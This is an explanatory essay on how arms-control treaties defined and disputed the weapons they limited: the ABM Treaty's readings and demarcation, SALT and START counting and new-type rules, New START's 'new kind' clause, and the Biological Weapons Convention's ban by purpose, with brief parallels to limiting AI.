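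The parties still had to decide how to treat new kinds of defences at fixed sites. The Soviet scientist Aleksandr Shchukin asked why they should forbid a technology that would make the permitted sites more efficient. Paul Nitze replied that a sufficiently capable device could make the limit of 100 interceptors meaningless. Shchukin then proposed that neither side deploy such a device until both had agreed on specific limits in the commission. The delegations turned this into Agreed Statement D in January and February 1972.

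The text is in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), which the heads of delegation initialled on the day of the signing. It begins by referring to the obligation not to deploy ABM systems except at the sites Article III permits. If systems "based on other physical principles" are "created in the future" and include components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars, specific limits on them are subject to discussion in the commission and agreement by amendment. Because the text says "substituting", the parties remained free to deploy devices that merely assisted a radar or an interceptor.

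### The Strategic Defense Initiative and the broad reading

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), included lasers and particle beams in space. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the treaty permitted the development and testing of defences based on new physical concepts. He relied on a study that Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had completed in two and a half weeks. After protests from Congress and allied governments, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that this new reading was "fully justified" but that the administration would run the programme under the old one for the time being.

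The two readings differed on one kind of activity:

| Activity | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a laser weapon at a fixed site on an agreed test range | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing a laser weapon in space | Allowed | Banned |
| Testing an interceptor rocket in space | Banned | Banned |
| Deploying a laser defence | Banned without an amendment | Banned without an amendment |

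Sofaer's argument is most persuasive if one begins with Agreed Statement D. If "ABM system" in Article II already covered lasers, Article III alone would forbid a laser defence, because it bans every deployment it does not list, and the delegations would not have needed a separate statement. If the term instead means a combination of the three listed components, as it plainly does in parts of Article III, the statement has a purpose, because it is the treaty's only rule on systems based on other physical principles. The statement restricts only the deployment of such systems, and it calls for talks once they have been created, so the drafters must have expected the parties to create them.

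The negotiating record also supported Sofaer. Throughout the autumn of 1971, the Soviets wanted to define ABM systems by their components and resisted limits on unspecified devices, even after Article V was settled. If Moscow had never accepted a ban on testing lasers in space, it could later deny being bound by one, while the United States remained bound. Shultz described this as "tying our hands while our adversary's hands are not tied at all". Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, rejects the broad reading but considers the negotiating history the best evidence for it.

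### The narrow reading

Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, defended the older reading, as did Garthoff and the delegation's former legal adviser, John Rhinelander. They pointed out that "currently" would be unnecessary if the list in Article II were complete. Agreed Statement D also refers to future inventions as "ABM systems" with "components", the same words Article V uses for what it bans. The drafters had good reason to write "created", because the parties could lawfully develop and test a new defence at a fixed site.

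Harbour also argues that the comma before "currently consisting of" makes the list descriptive rather than restrictive. A comma is weak evidence for the meaning of a treaty whose Russian text is equally authentic. The wording of Agreed Statement D is better evidence, because under the broad reading the same term must mean one thing in the statement and another in Article V.

The order of drafting explains the redundancy that Sofaer found. The delegations finished Agreed Statement D in the winter but did not settle the wording of Article III until late April, so the statement was not redundant when they wrote it. Garthoff also observed that no rule forbids a treaty from saying the same thing twice.

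Sofaer answered the Karpov exchange by suggesting that "future components" might mean better radars and faster interceptors. But Karpov was explaining why the treaty no longer needed the phrase "other devices", which the Americans had put in to cover things other than radars and interceptors. The Soviet objections that continued after September mostly concerned deployment at fixed sites, which remained unsettled, and the danger to Soviet air defences. In 1987 Sofaer conceded that the parties had believed Articles I, II and III together barred the deployment of all devices based on other physical principles. If the term "ABM systems" includes lasers in Article III, it is hard to see how it could exclude them in Article V.

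Both governments had also described the treaty in the narrow sense for years. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on developing and testing space-based systems applied to lasers. James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, opposed it for that reason. During missile talks in 1976, Karpov remarked that the word "currently" had suited the ABM Treaty because the treaty's duration was unlimited. In 1983 a senior Soviet general, Nikolai Chervov, cited Article V as a ban on defences using lasers and beam weapons. Neither country tested such a weapon in space, but Harbour rightly gives this less weight because neither yet had the technology.

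This evidence strongly favors the narrow reading, but the drafting left more room for argument than necessary. The American delegates gave up an explicit phrase in return for an oral assurance that was preserved only in their own secret records. They also had orders to conceal the technology they wanted to limit, while the Soviets concealed theirs. Harbour blames this mutual secrecy for much of the confusion in the record.

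The dispute began in 1985, when the treaty was thirteen years old and successive administrations, including Reagan's, had read it narrowly. Its untidy wording doesn't explain that timing. Reagan gave the reason at a press conference quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, saying that as SDI developed, the narrow interpretation "could interfere with and set us back in what we were trying to accomplish". Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet arms negotiator, says the two governments had completely reversed their positions on missile defence since 1964, and that the subject was the main reason the summits of 1985 and 1986 ended without agreements.

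The legal work followed the policy. In February 1987, sixteen months after McFarlane's announcement, Sofaer advised the White House in his *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State* that the study of how the parties had behaved since 1972 was still incomplete. When he delivered his study to Congress that May, he called the broad reading "fully justified by the treaty text and its negotiating history", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. He acknowledged that some officials had implied otherwise to the Senate in 1972.

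The broad reading may not have helped SDI much, although the Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the most essential projects could not go ahead without it. The weapon closest to deployment was a rocket that would home in on missiles from orbit, and Article V bans space-based interceptor missiles on either reading. In the February memorandum, Sofaer warned that many of the planned tests would be lawful only if the government could show that these rockets were not "missiles". He also noted that the treaty does not define a "component" based on other physical principles, which would have been a problem for either side. A small laser fired in orbit to study how a beam spreads might be an experiment or a component, and the treaty gives no measure of power or range for deciding which.

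Congress settled the matter in practice. In late 1987 it effectively denied money for tests that the narrow reading prohibited. In 1988 the Senate attached a condition to another missile treaty that barred presidents from reinterpreting that treaty contrary to the understanding on which senators had approved it. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. The ambiguity had given the Reagan administration a way to escape an obligation without the political damage of withdrawing. More explicit wording would have prevented this, though it could not have made the administration want the treaty.

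### "Tested in an ABM mode"

Ordinary air defences raised a more immediate problem, because a good enough anti-aircraft missile might also hit a warhead. Article VI therefore forbids the parties to give other missiles, launchers or radars the capability to counter strategic missiles, or to test them "in an ABM mode". The treaty does not define the phrase. In April 1972 the American delegation listed examples, such as firing an interceptor at a target that flies like a strategic missile, but this unilateral statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

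The United States later objected to the use of Soviet air-defence radars at the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan. The Soviets stopped soon after the Americans raised the objection in the Standing Consultative Commission, and on 1 November 1978 the two commissioners initialled an agreed statement defining "tested in an ABM mode". *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) recorded how the definition applied to radars used as test instruments. The rule for phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, depends partly on their "potential", the average power in watts multiplied by the antenna's area in square metres. A radar with a potential above three million, for example 40,000 watts and 100 square metres, was allowed only at an agreed ABM test range. The parties also agreed that a radar did not count as tracking a missile that merely passed through its field of view, and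 that doubtful cases would go to the commission.

The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985) went further and restricted the operation of air-defence equipment during ABM tests. The commissioners concluded it in June, four months before McFarlane's announcement. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that year called the commission "an Orwellian memory-hole" for American complaints, but its record on this phrase was considerably better. The original wording was defective, and the commission fixed it without amending the treaty because both governments still wanted the rule to work.

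The commission could do less when a government had decided to break a rule. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, but Agreed Statement F exempted large radars for tracking objects in space from its limit on potential. In 1983 American intelligence discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government said for years that the radar was for tracking satellites. In 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that it violated the treaty, and the government agreed to dismantle it. By choosing that site, the Soviets had probably saved the cost of building one or two radars in remote north-eastern Siberia. The exemption for space tracking gave them an excuse, but the location rule was clear enough for the United States to identify the breach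 while the radar was still an empty shell.

### The line drawn in 1997

The treaty limits defences against "strategic" missiles but not those against shorter-range missiles, and it does not define the line between the two. This became a more pressing problem after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, because the attacks increased American interest in more capable defences against shorter-range missiles, which were already in development. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) explains that the United States wanted assurance that the treaty did not cover these systems, while Russia wanted to limit their capabilities in case the United States used them against Russian strategic missiles.

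After almost four years of talks, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements on 26 September 1997. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), a land-, sea- or air-based defence complies with Article VI if, during tests, its interceptor never exceeds 3 kilometres per second and the target never exceeds 5 kilometres per second or a range of 3,500 kilometres.

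The two limits on the target are close to equivalent, because a ballistic missile's speed largely determines how far it flies. Ignoring the atmosphere, the Earth's rotation and the height at which the engine stops, the lowest speed *v* that carries a missile a distance *d* is given by

v² = v_e² × s / (1 + s), where s = sin(d / 2R)

Here *v_e* is the Earth's escape velocity, 11.2 kilometres per second, *R* is its radius, 6,371 kilometres, and the angle is in radians. A range of 3,500 kilometres requires about 5.2 kilometres per second, and an intercontinental range of 10,000 kilometres requires about 7.2. The permitted targets were therefore much slower than the missiles the treaty protected. The other party could also observe a test target's speed from a distance, but could only guess at an interceptor's "capability".

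The second statement covered faster interceptors and settled much less. It barred its signatories from testing these interceptors against targets above the same limits or basing them in space, but let each government decide whether a fast system complied with the treaty. Space-based interceptors counted as faster than 3 kilometres per second whatever their actual speed. The numerical limits therefore permitted the systems that worried Russia least, but the others remained in dispute.

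The 1972 wording was at fault here. Its drafters knew that air defences might improve, but they banned the improvement in general terms, without setting a measurable limit. The 1997 statements would have partly corrected this, but they never took effect. President Clinton had promised to send them to the Senate once Russia's parliament approved a separate treaty on offensive missiles. It did so in April 2000, but he never submitted them. Many members of Congress no longer wanted a clearer ABM Treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, some objected to the accompanying agreement on successors to the Soviet Union because it would keep the treaty alive.

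### Withdrawal in 2002

By then the United States was planning a limited defence of its whole territory against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. The Federation of American Scientists' collection *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts* includes an American draft protocol of January 2000 that would have amended the treaty to permit this. Russia refused. Its officials called the treaty the cornerstone of strategic stability and maintained that their position had never changed, but Podvig (2000) found in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* that it had shifted several times in the preceding years.

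On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that Article XV requires, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The American notice cited the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction as the "extraordinary events" that justified leaving. Article XV lets the departing party judge whether such events have occurred. Finke reviewed the ABM Treaty and other arms and environmental agreements as precedents in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), and found none that specified criteria for ending the whole agreement.

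In 1972 the American delegation tried to specify a ground for withdrawal, declaring that failure to agree on fuller limits for offensive missiles within five years could jeopardise American supreme interests and justify leaving the treaty. Five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in because it still wanted the treaty.

The defence that the Bush administration later built in Alaska and California uses interceptor missiles in fixed launchers, guided by radars. All three components are in the 1972 list, and Article I explicitly forbids a national defence. The system was therefore forbidden under any reading of "currently" or of Agreed Statement D. The treaty ended over a technology that its drafters had understood well, when no country had deployed a laser against long-range missiles.

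## Missile treaties and the definition of a new type

On 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and an Interim Agreement that froze offensive missile launchers for five years. The two agreements are called SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Neither provided for inspectors. Satellites could count silos and submarines, but they could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone or what its designers planned to do with it. For the next four decades, negotiators looked for visible features that could serve as proxies for warhead counts and designers' plans.

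Even the count of submarine missiles involved some guesswork. The Soviet Union could have up to 950, but it had to scrap an older missile for each new one above 740. American intelligence put the actual number, including missiles on submarines under construction, between 708 and 752. Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, called 740 "a relatively safe arbitrary figure" near the top of that range. It also fit the 950 limit, since the Soviets had 209 old land-based missiles to trade in and 950 minus 209 is 741.

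### A "heavy" missile without a definition

American planners worried most about large missiles such as the Soviet SS-9, because a large missile can carry more or bigger warheads to use against American silos. The measure of this capacity is throw-weight, the combined weight of the warheads, the equipment that aims and releases them, and any decoys. The Interim Agreement barred the parties from converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but its text, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), defines neither word.

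At the Moscow summit, Nixon and Brezhnev tried to limit directly how much silos and missiles could grow in size. According to the State Department's record, they agreed in principle that neither should grow "significantly". Brezhnev asked whether that meant 5 per cent or 10, and Nixon wanted to stay within 15. Brezhnev also objected to either side issuing its own interpretation: "What kind of an agreement would it be if it leads to interpretations?"

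The limit on missiles was soon dropped. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Henry Kissinger tells the Soviet negotiators on 25 May that the Americans have not insisted on limiting missile volume, only the dimensions of silos. Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, resisted a percentage even for silos, asking what the two sides would do about a silo that grew by 15½ per cent. The parties settled on "10-15 percent" for silos. For missiles, the American delegation could only issue a unilateral statement that it would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest existing light missile.

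By early 1975 the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-19 to succeed the light SS-11. According to data the two governments exchanged years later, the SS-11 had a throw-weight of 1,200 kilograms and the SS-19 had a throw-weight of 4,350. The United States raised the matter in the consultative commission. But a government report reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) conceded that the missile's size did not violate the agreement, and that the Soviet delegation had made clear in 1972 that it did not accept the American statement. Critics in the United States still accused Moscow of evading the ban, and some Americans later treated the statement as a rule, although it had recorded a disagreement.

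The silo limit was easy to check but restricted missiles only loosely, because engineers could build a missile that filled more of its silo. The percentage also left the permitted increase in silo volume unclear. A 15 per cent increase in diameter alone raises a silo's volume by 32 per cent (1.15² = 1.32), and adding 15 per cent to the depth as well raises it by 52 per cent (1.15³ = 1.52). The SALT II treaty, signed in June 1979, settled this by capping the increase in volume at 32 per cent.

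Defining a heavy missile took longer. A November 1975 draft in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library lists the definition as unresolved. SALT II defined a heavy missile as one whose launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light missile either side had deployed. That missile was the SS-19, which had caused the dispute, so the definition counted it as light and prevented only further growth in light missiles.

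### Counting a missile by its tests

By the 1970s both countries were fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that could each hit a different target. Neither country could count the other's warheads by satellite. But a military is unlikely to rely on a warhead arrangement it has never flown, and the other side could track test flights by radar and listen to the missile's radio signals.

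SALT II therefore counted by type. If a party had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if it carried only one warhead. Launchers were also counted by type, so a silo of a type developed and tested for MIRVed missiles counted as a MIRV launcher whatever missile it held. The treaty, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, allowed each party at most 820 launchers for land-based MIRVed missiles. According to the parties' agreed data for November 1978, published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had 550 and the Soviet Union 576.

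At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, silos for the single-warhead SS-11 stood among similar silos for the MIRVed SS-19, so the parties agreed to count every launcher in both areas as MIRVed. The Soviets similarly complained that silos for the American single-warhead Minuteman II were hard to tell from those for the MIRVed Minuteman III. Weather shelters over the silos made the problem worse. Senate Foreign Relations Committee documents show that the United States stopped using them in May 1979 to help settle the issue.

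Another rule barred each existing type of land-based missile from carrying more warheads than the most it had carried in a test. Minuteman III had been tested with up to seven, but no deployed missile had more than three. Counting seven warheads for each of the 550 missiles would have given 3,850, when the real total was at most 1,650. The United States separately promised to keep to three. The drafters also anticipated tests in which a missile manoeuvred as if to release a warhead but did not release one, and they counted each such manoeuvre towards the maximum.

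Bombers needed a different solution because the Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers, although their type was listed as a heavy bomber. It agreed to give these tankers "functionally related observable differences" within six months of the treaty's entry into force. These were visible features showing that an aircraft could not do a heavy bomber's job, so a cosmetic change such as new paint would not have qualified.

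All these rules tended to overcount weapons, but they were useful because a government did not have to prove what was inside any particular silo of its rival's. If the rival wanted a missile to count as carrying one warhead, it had to avoid testing that missile with several. The drawback was that a party could not get credit for actually carrying fewer warheads than the rules counted.

### The 5 per cent rule

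SALT II allowed each party one new type of light intercontinental missile and let it modernise existing ones, so the negotiators had to decide when a modified missile became a new one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) explains that the Carter administration first wanted to ban nearly all modifications, including better guidance. The Defense Department objected because it had planned upgrades of its own. Changes of less than 5 per cent would also have been hard to detect from photographs and remote monitoring, and in 1978 the delegations agreed on 5 per cent as the threshold.

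A missile was new if it differed from those flight-tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or in the propellant type (liquid or solid) of any stage. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent. The weight limits mattered because a missile 5 per cent longer and 5 per cent wider has almost 16 per cent more volume.

In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the ten-warhead SS-24, which it declared as its one new type. In February 1983 it tested the SS-25, a smaller, road-mobile missile with a single warhead. It described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, a three-stage solid-fuel missile that it had first tested in 1965 and deployed only 60 of.

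The rule required a comparison with the SS-13, but the United States had never obtained complete data on that missile's launch-weight and throw-weight because American surveillance had been poorer in the 1960s. The Soviets were also encrypting much of the SS-25's telemetry, the test data a missile radios to the ground. SALT II banned encryption only when it impeded verification. According to *SALT Shakers*, a contemporary press article, this wording was vague because both countries wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and because a more specific rule would have revealed what American intelligence could intercept.

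The governments' claims about throw-weight differed widely. The American figures come from two other press reports, *Two Sticking Points of SALT* and *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*. The last row uses data exchanged for the 1991 START treaty.

| Basis | Throw-weight of the SS-25 compared with the SS-13 |
|---|---|
| Soviet claim | Within 5% |
| US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | 50% greater |
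| Another report of the Reagan administration's estimate | 100% greater |
| START data (1,000 kg and 600 kg) | 67% greater |

Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. For the true difference to be 5 per cent rather than 50, they would have had to underestimate the SS-13 and overestimate the SS-25 by a factor of 1.2 each. Errors of that size were conceivable for a missile last studied closely in the 1960s, so the Federation of American Scientists had reason to call the charge unproven in 1984. The START figures suggest that the Soviet claim was false. They are not quite conclusive, because the two treaties defined throw-weight slightly differently, but the difference between the missiles is thirteen times the permitted margin.

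The Americans also charged that the SS-25 broke a rule meant to stop a party from secretly adding warheads. On a single-warhead missile with a device for aiming the warhead, the warhead had to make up at least half the throw-weight, so two such warheads would leave nothing for the equipment that releases them. American intelligence estimated the SS-25's share at 40 to 50 per cent. The Soviets put it above 50, and implied that they had flown a lighter instrument package in place of the warhead. Even at 40 per cent, two warheads would have left only a fifth of the throw-weight for everything else, so the danger of a hidden second warhead was small.

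Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, confirmed in 1985 that the Soviet Union was deploying the missile and called it an "unquestionable violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact* reported. The Senate had never approved SALT II, but both governments had said they would observe it. The United States gave up that commitment in 1986, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

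Better drafting could have prevented much of this dispute. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the United States could have listed the missiles eligible for modernisation. It had taken that approach with another Soviet missile, the SS-16, which the treaty banned by name. Negotiators could also have required each side to declare the dimensions and weights of its existing missiles, because the 5 per cent limit could not be applied precisely without those figures.

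The rule was also a poor guide to how dangerous a missile was. The SS-25 was mobile and had one warhead, which made it hard to destroy and of limited use for a surprise attack. American advisers were recommending a similar missile for their own country. Yet the Soviets could make what one American official called "endless, elegant modifications" to the SS-18 and SS-19, which carried up to ten and six warheads respectively. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) quotes a warning by American analysts in the late 1970s that the Soviets could soon destroy about 90 per cent of the American land-based force with as few as 210 missiles. At ten warheads each, 210 missiles would supply about two for each of the 1,054 American silos.

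Whether two were enough depended mostly on accuracy. A common approximation of a warhead's power against a silo is

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

where *Y* is the yield and *CEP* is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. Halving the miss distance quadruples *K*, and a designer would need eight times the yield to get the same result. A better guidance system can do this without changing a missile's length or weight by 5 per cent. The negotiators had limited what they could measure and left the most important improvement free, a risk that also arises when training compute stands in for an AI model's capability.

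### START and the "new kind" clause

START largely solved the baseline problem. The parties declared the technical characteristics of each missile type, displayed missiles to each other's inspectors and, with a few exceptions, stopped encrypting telemetry. They could then accept a looser definition of a new type. The thresholds were changes of 10 per cent in launch-weight or length, and 5 per cent in the diameter of the first stage. A change in throw-weight counted only if it reached 21 per cent and the length of the first stage also changed by at least 5 per cent.

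START also had a rule for missiles that could carry more warheads than their owner admitted. For certain new types, including any declared with a single warhead, the parties set a minimum warhead count by dividing 40 per cent of the throw-weight by the weight of the lightest warhead and rounding down. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and a 150-kilogram warhead would count as carrying at least two.

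*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the verification of START or its successor, New START. Because inspectors could check missiles on site, New START, signed in 2010, could count the warheads actually on each deployed missile. Bombers normally stand unloaded, so the treaty kept an artificial rule that counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, though a B-52 can carry twenty nuclear cruise missiles.

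Inspecting a weapon and checking its dimensions helps little if the weapon falls outside a treaty's definitions of missiles and bombers. Under Article V of New START, a party that believed a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging could raise it in the treaty's commission. The clause did not define "new kind" or require the other party to delay deployment. The United States also wanted to be free to deploy new weapons without delay. During the negotiations, it said it would not treat future long-range non-nuclear weapons as new kinds if they fell outside the treaty's existing definitions. Russia disagreed.

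In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian weapons. Two fitted the existing definitions reasonably well. Sarmat was a heavy intercontinental missile, and Avangard was a vehicle that was launched on an SS-19 missile and glided for much of its flight. Russia accepted that the treaty covered both and showed Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019. The other three were Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile launched from land, and Kinzhal, a ballistic missile carried by a fighter aircraft. American officials raised these as possible new kinds of arms, but Russia replied that the treaty did not cover them.

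The clause gave Washington little more than a right to ask questions. Agreed Statement D of the ABM Treaty had been stricter, since it barred the deployment of a new kind of defence until the parties amended the treaty. A similar rule in New START would have made Russia seek agreement before deploying Poseidon, but it would also have given Moscow a veto over American non-nuclear weapons, which the Senate would probably have rejected. NIPP (2026), an American think tank's monograph, links Russian violations of New START and another missile treaty to the growth of Russia's nuclear capability. But fielding the three weapons was not itself a violation, because no article forbade it.

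Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, though it said it would respect the numerical limits, and both countries then stopped sharing their regular data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with the status of the three weapons unsettled. If the two governments negotiate again, they will have no inspected record of what either has built since 2020, which they will need to apply a rule based on percentage changes.

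## The Biological Weapons Convention and its ban by purpose

The missile treaties limited objects that satellites could photograph and engineers could weigh. But a biological weapon and a vaccine can start from the same culture in a flask. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, therefore names no germs and sets no quantities. Its ban depends on purpose, an approach known as the "general purpose criterion", although the convention doesn't use that phrase.

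### Why the drafters made no list

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both gas and germs, and diplomats kept treating them as one subject until 1968, when Britain proposed dealing with germs first. Robinson (2008), in *Bringing the CBW Conventions Closer Together*, finds Britain's reasons "still not entirely clear". The United States, which came to support the idea, argued that armies had used chemical weapons in modern wars and kept them to deter attack, so they would not give them up without reliable assurance that their rivals would do the same. Biological weapons looked easier to ban. President Nixon renounced them unilaterally in November 1969.

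Governments knew something about how widely biological weapons could spread infection, but less about how an outbreak would then develop among people. Robinson describes a 1964 American trial in the Pacific that reportedly showed a single aircraft could spread an infectious dose over nearly 5,000 square kilometres, based on the effect on caged monkeys. According to Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the World Health Organization reported in 1970 that the consequences of using such weapons would be largely uncertain and unpredictable.

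Nobody could foresee the agents either. In 1969 a Defense Department research official told Congress that within five to ten years scientists could probably make a microbe that differed in important ways from any known cause of disease. The first paper on splicing DNA from different organisms came out in October 1972, six months after the treaty opened for signature.

A list would have omitted every such invention. It would also have been too broad, because it would have included anthrax and plague, which doctors, vets and vaccine makers need. Nearly all the research behind a germ weapon can pass as ordinary medicine until someone works out how to spread the germ on purpose.

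### Article I, phrase by phrase

The formula comes from a draft that the British minister Fred Mulley presented in Geneva on 10 July 1969. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, reprints it. In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons. On 5 August it and the United States submitted identical drafts, one of which is in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*. Press headlines indexed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* show that Britain refused to sponsor that text and proposed changes with Canada. The final version followed on 28 September.

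| | British draft, July 1969 | US-Soviet draft, August 1971 | Final text, September 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxins | Not mentioned | Included | Included, "whatever their origin or method of production" |
| Test for an agent | "no independent peaceful justification" | "no justification" | "no justification" |
| Purposes allowed | "prophylactic or other purposes" | "prophylactic or other peaceful purposes" | "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" |
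| Ban on use | Yes, "never in any circumstances" | No separate ban | No separate ban |
| Ban on research aimed at weapons | Yes | No | No |

In the final text each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain what the article describes. The August draft had said only "not to". The stronger phrase rules out the reservations about retaliation that many states had attached to the Geneva Protocol, so even a party attacked with plague may not keep plague bombs to retaliate with. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) contrasts the Protocol's reciprocal promises with the 1972 treaty, under which each party binds itself separately.

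The convention does not define "microbial or other biological agents". The British ban on use had applied to agents "causing death or disease by infection or infestation" in people, animals or crops. The final text omits that description, so it can also cover a microbe bred to spoil fuel or corrode equipment. This has become a practical concern. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) counts attacks on agriculture and materiel among the threats that measures under the treaty should cover.

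Toxins are poisons that living things make, though chemists can synthesise some of them. If the treaty had said only "toxins", a government could have called a synthetic one a chemical and kept it. The treaty rules that out by covering toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". The comma before "or toxins" makes that phrase seem to describe only toxins, not microbes. This ambiguity mattered once people could build microbes too.

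The central test applies to agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for a peaceful purpose. A state breaches it by holding more of an agent than the peaceful use needs, even if the agent is of a type that has peaceful uses. Read literally, "and" would require both the type and the quantity to be unjustified, so a state with a tonne of anthrax spores could plead that anthrax has peaceful uses. The general rule of treaty interpretation excludes that reading because it would defeat the treaty's object. The wording also leaves the holder having to justify what it has, though the treaty doesn't say to whom. The word "independent" in the British draft presumably meant that the peaceful reason must stand on its own and not be a by-product of military work.

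"Prophylactic" refers to preventing disease, chiefly through vaccines. "Protective", added last, covers most of what armies call biodefence, including masks, filters and detectors. In the United Nations legal library's note on the convention, Tuzmukhamedov (2021) points out that the treaty never defines "peaceful purposes", though another article gives the prevention of disease as an example.

A second paragraph bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins" in war or for any other hostile purpose. Like the later protocol on blinding lasers, it bans items according to what they were designed to do, and it has no exception for protective purposes.

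### One culture, held lawfully and unlawfully

Suppose a public health institute keeps a few vials of a virulent anthrax strain to test a new vaccine on animals. The convention allows this because the strain has a recognised use and the amount fits the planned tests. But if the institute grows hundreds of litres of the same strain and cannot say which experiments need them, its government is in breach of the convention.

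A company may lawfully grow thousands of litres of a weakened strain to make cattle vaccine. Quantity counts as evidence of purpose, but no set figure separates lawful from unlawful production.

In the hardest variation, the vials are unchanged, but the defence ministry has quietly asked the institute to find out which strain would survive best in a bomb. Holding them is now unlawful because the purpose is hostile, though an inspector who opened the freezer would see no difference. A purpose rule covers this case, which a list with quantity limits would miss, but proving the hostile purpose takes documents or witnesses.

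### How the parties updated the treaty without amending it

Under Article XI, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so amending the treaty could leave states bound by different versions of the ban. The parties have never amended it and have relied instead on review conferences. Article XII requires these conferences to consider new scientific and technological developments, and they have issued agreed interpretations of Article I.

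| Conference | What the parties agreed that Article I covers |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Natural and artificially created agents, synthetic versions of toxins, and developments in genetic engineering |
| 1991 | Agents that harm animals and plants as well as people |
| 1996 | Applications of genome studies; any use that is not for a peaceful purpose |
| 2006 | Altered agents and their components, and developments in all relevant fields of science |

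The 1986 conference settled the problem of the comma by applying "whatever their origin or method of production" to microbes and toxins alike. So when American researchers assembled a working poliovirus from chemically made DNA in 2002, it clearly counted as a biological agent even though it had no natural parent. The same words also covered synthetic biology, in which engineers design and build genetic material instead of only moving existing genes around.

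According to CBW Events' *September 2016 selections* (2016), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff complained in September 1971 that the negotiators had dropped the British article banning use. In 1996 Iran proposed adding the word "use" to the treaty. The conference instead addressed the omission by declaring that use was effectively already a violation of Article I. As the ICRC explains, nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it.

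The parties adopted these readings by consensus, so the readings count when anyone interprets the treaty. Agreement was easy because each reading only confirmed that a broad phrase was as broad as it looked, and no government had to give up anything it admitted to having. But the need for consensus can also prevent new readings. The 2022 conference met after Russia had accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and it ended without the usual article-by-article declaration. The earlier readings still stand, but the parties have added nothing to them since 2016.

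PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents* finds that doubtful cases remain where formulations and applications differ from those of past state programmes. Robinson worries most about bioregulators, natural substances that control functions such as mood or blood pressure. The biological and chemical treaties both ban them as weapons, and Robinson argues that this overlap has let officials under each treaty leave bioregulators to the other.

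### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text. About two years after signing, it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to expand the weapons programme it had promised to end. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared smallpox, plague and anthrax for use as weapons and worked on making germs resistant to antibiotics. Robinson cites an account of a project called Bonfire, which supposedly ran from 1974 to 1989 and tried to create new toxin weapons from human regulatory peptides.

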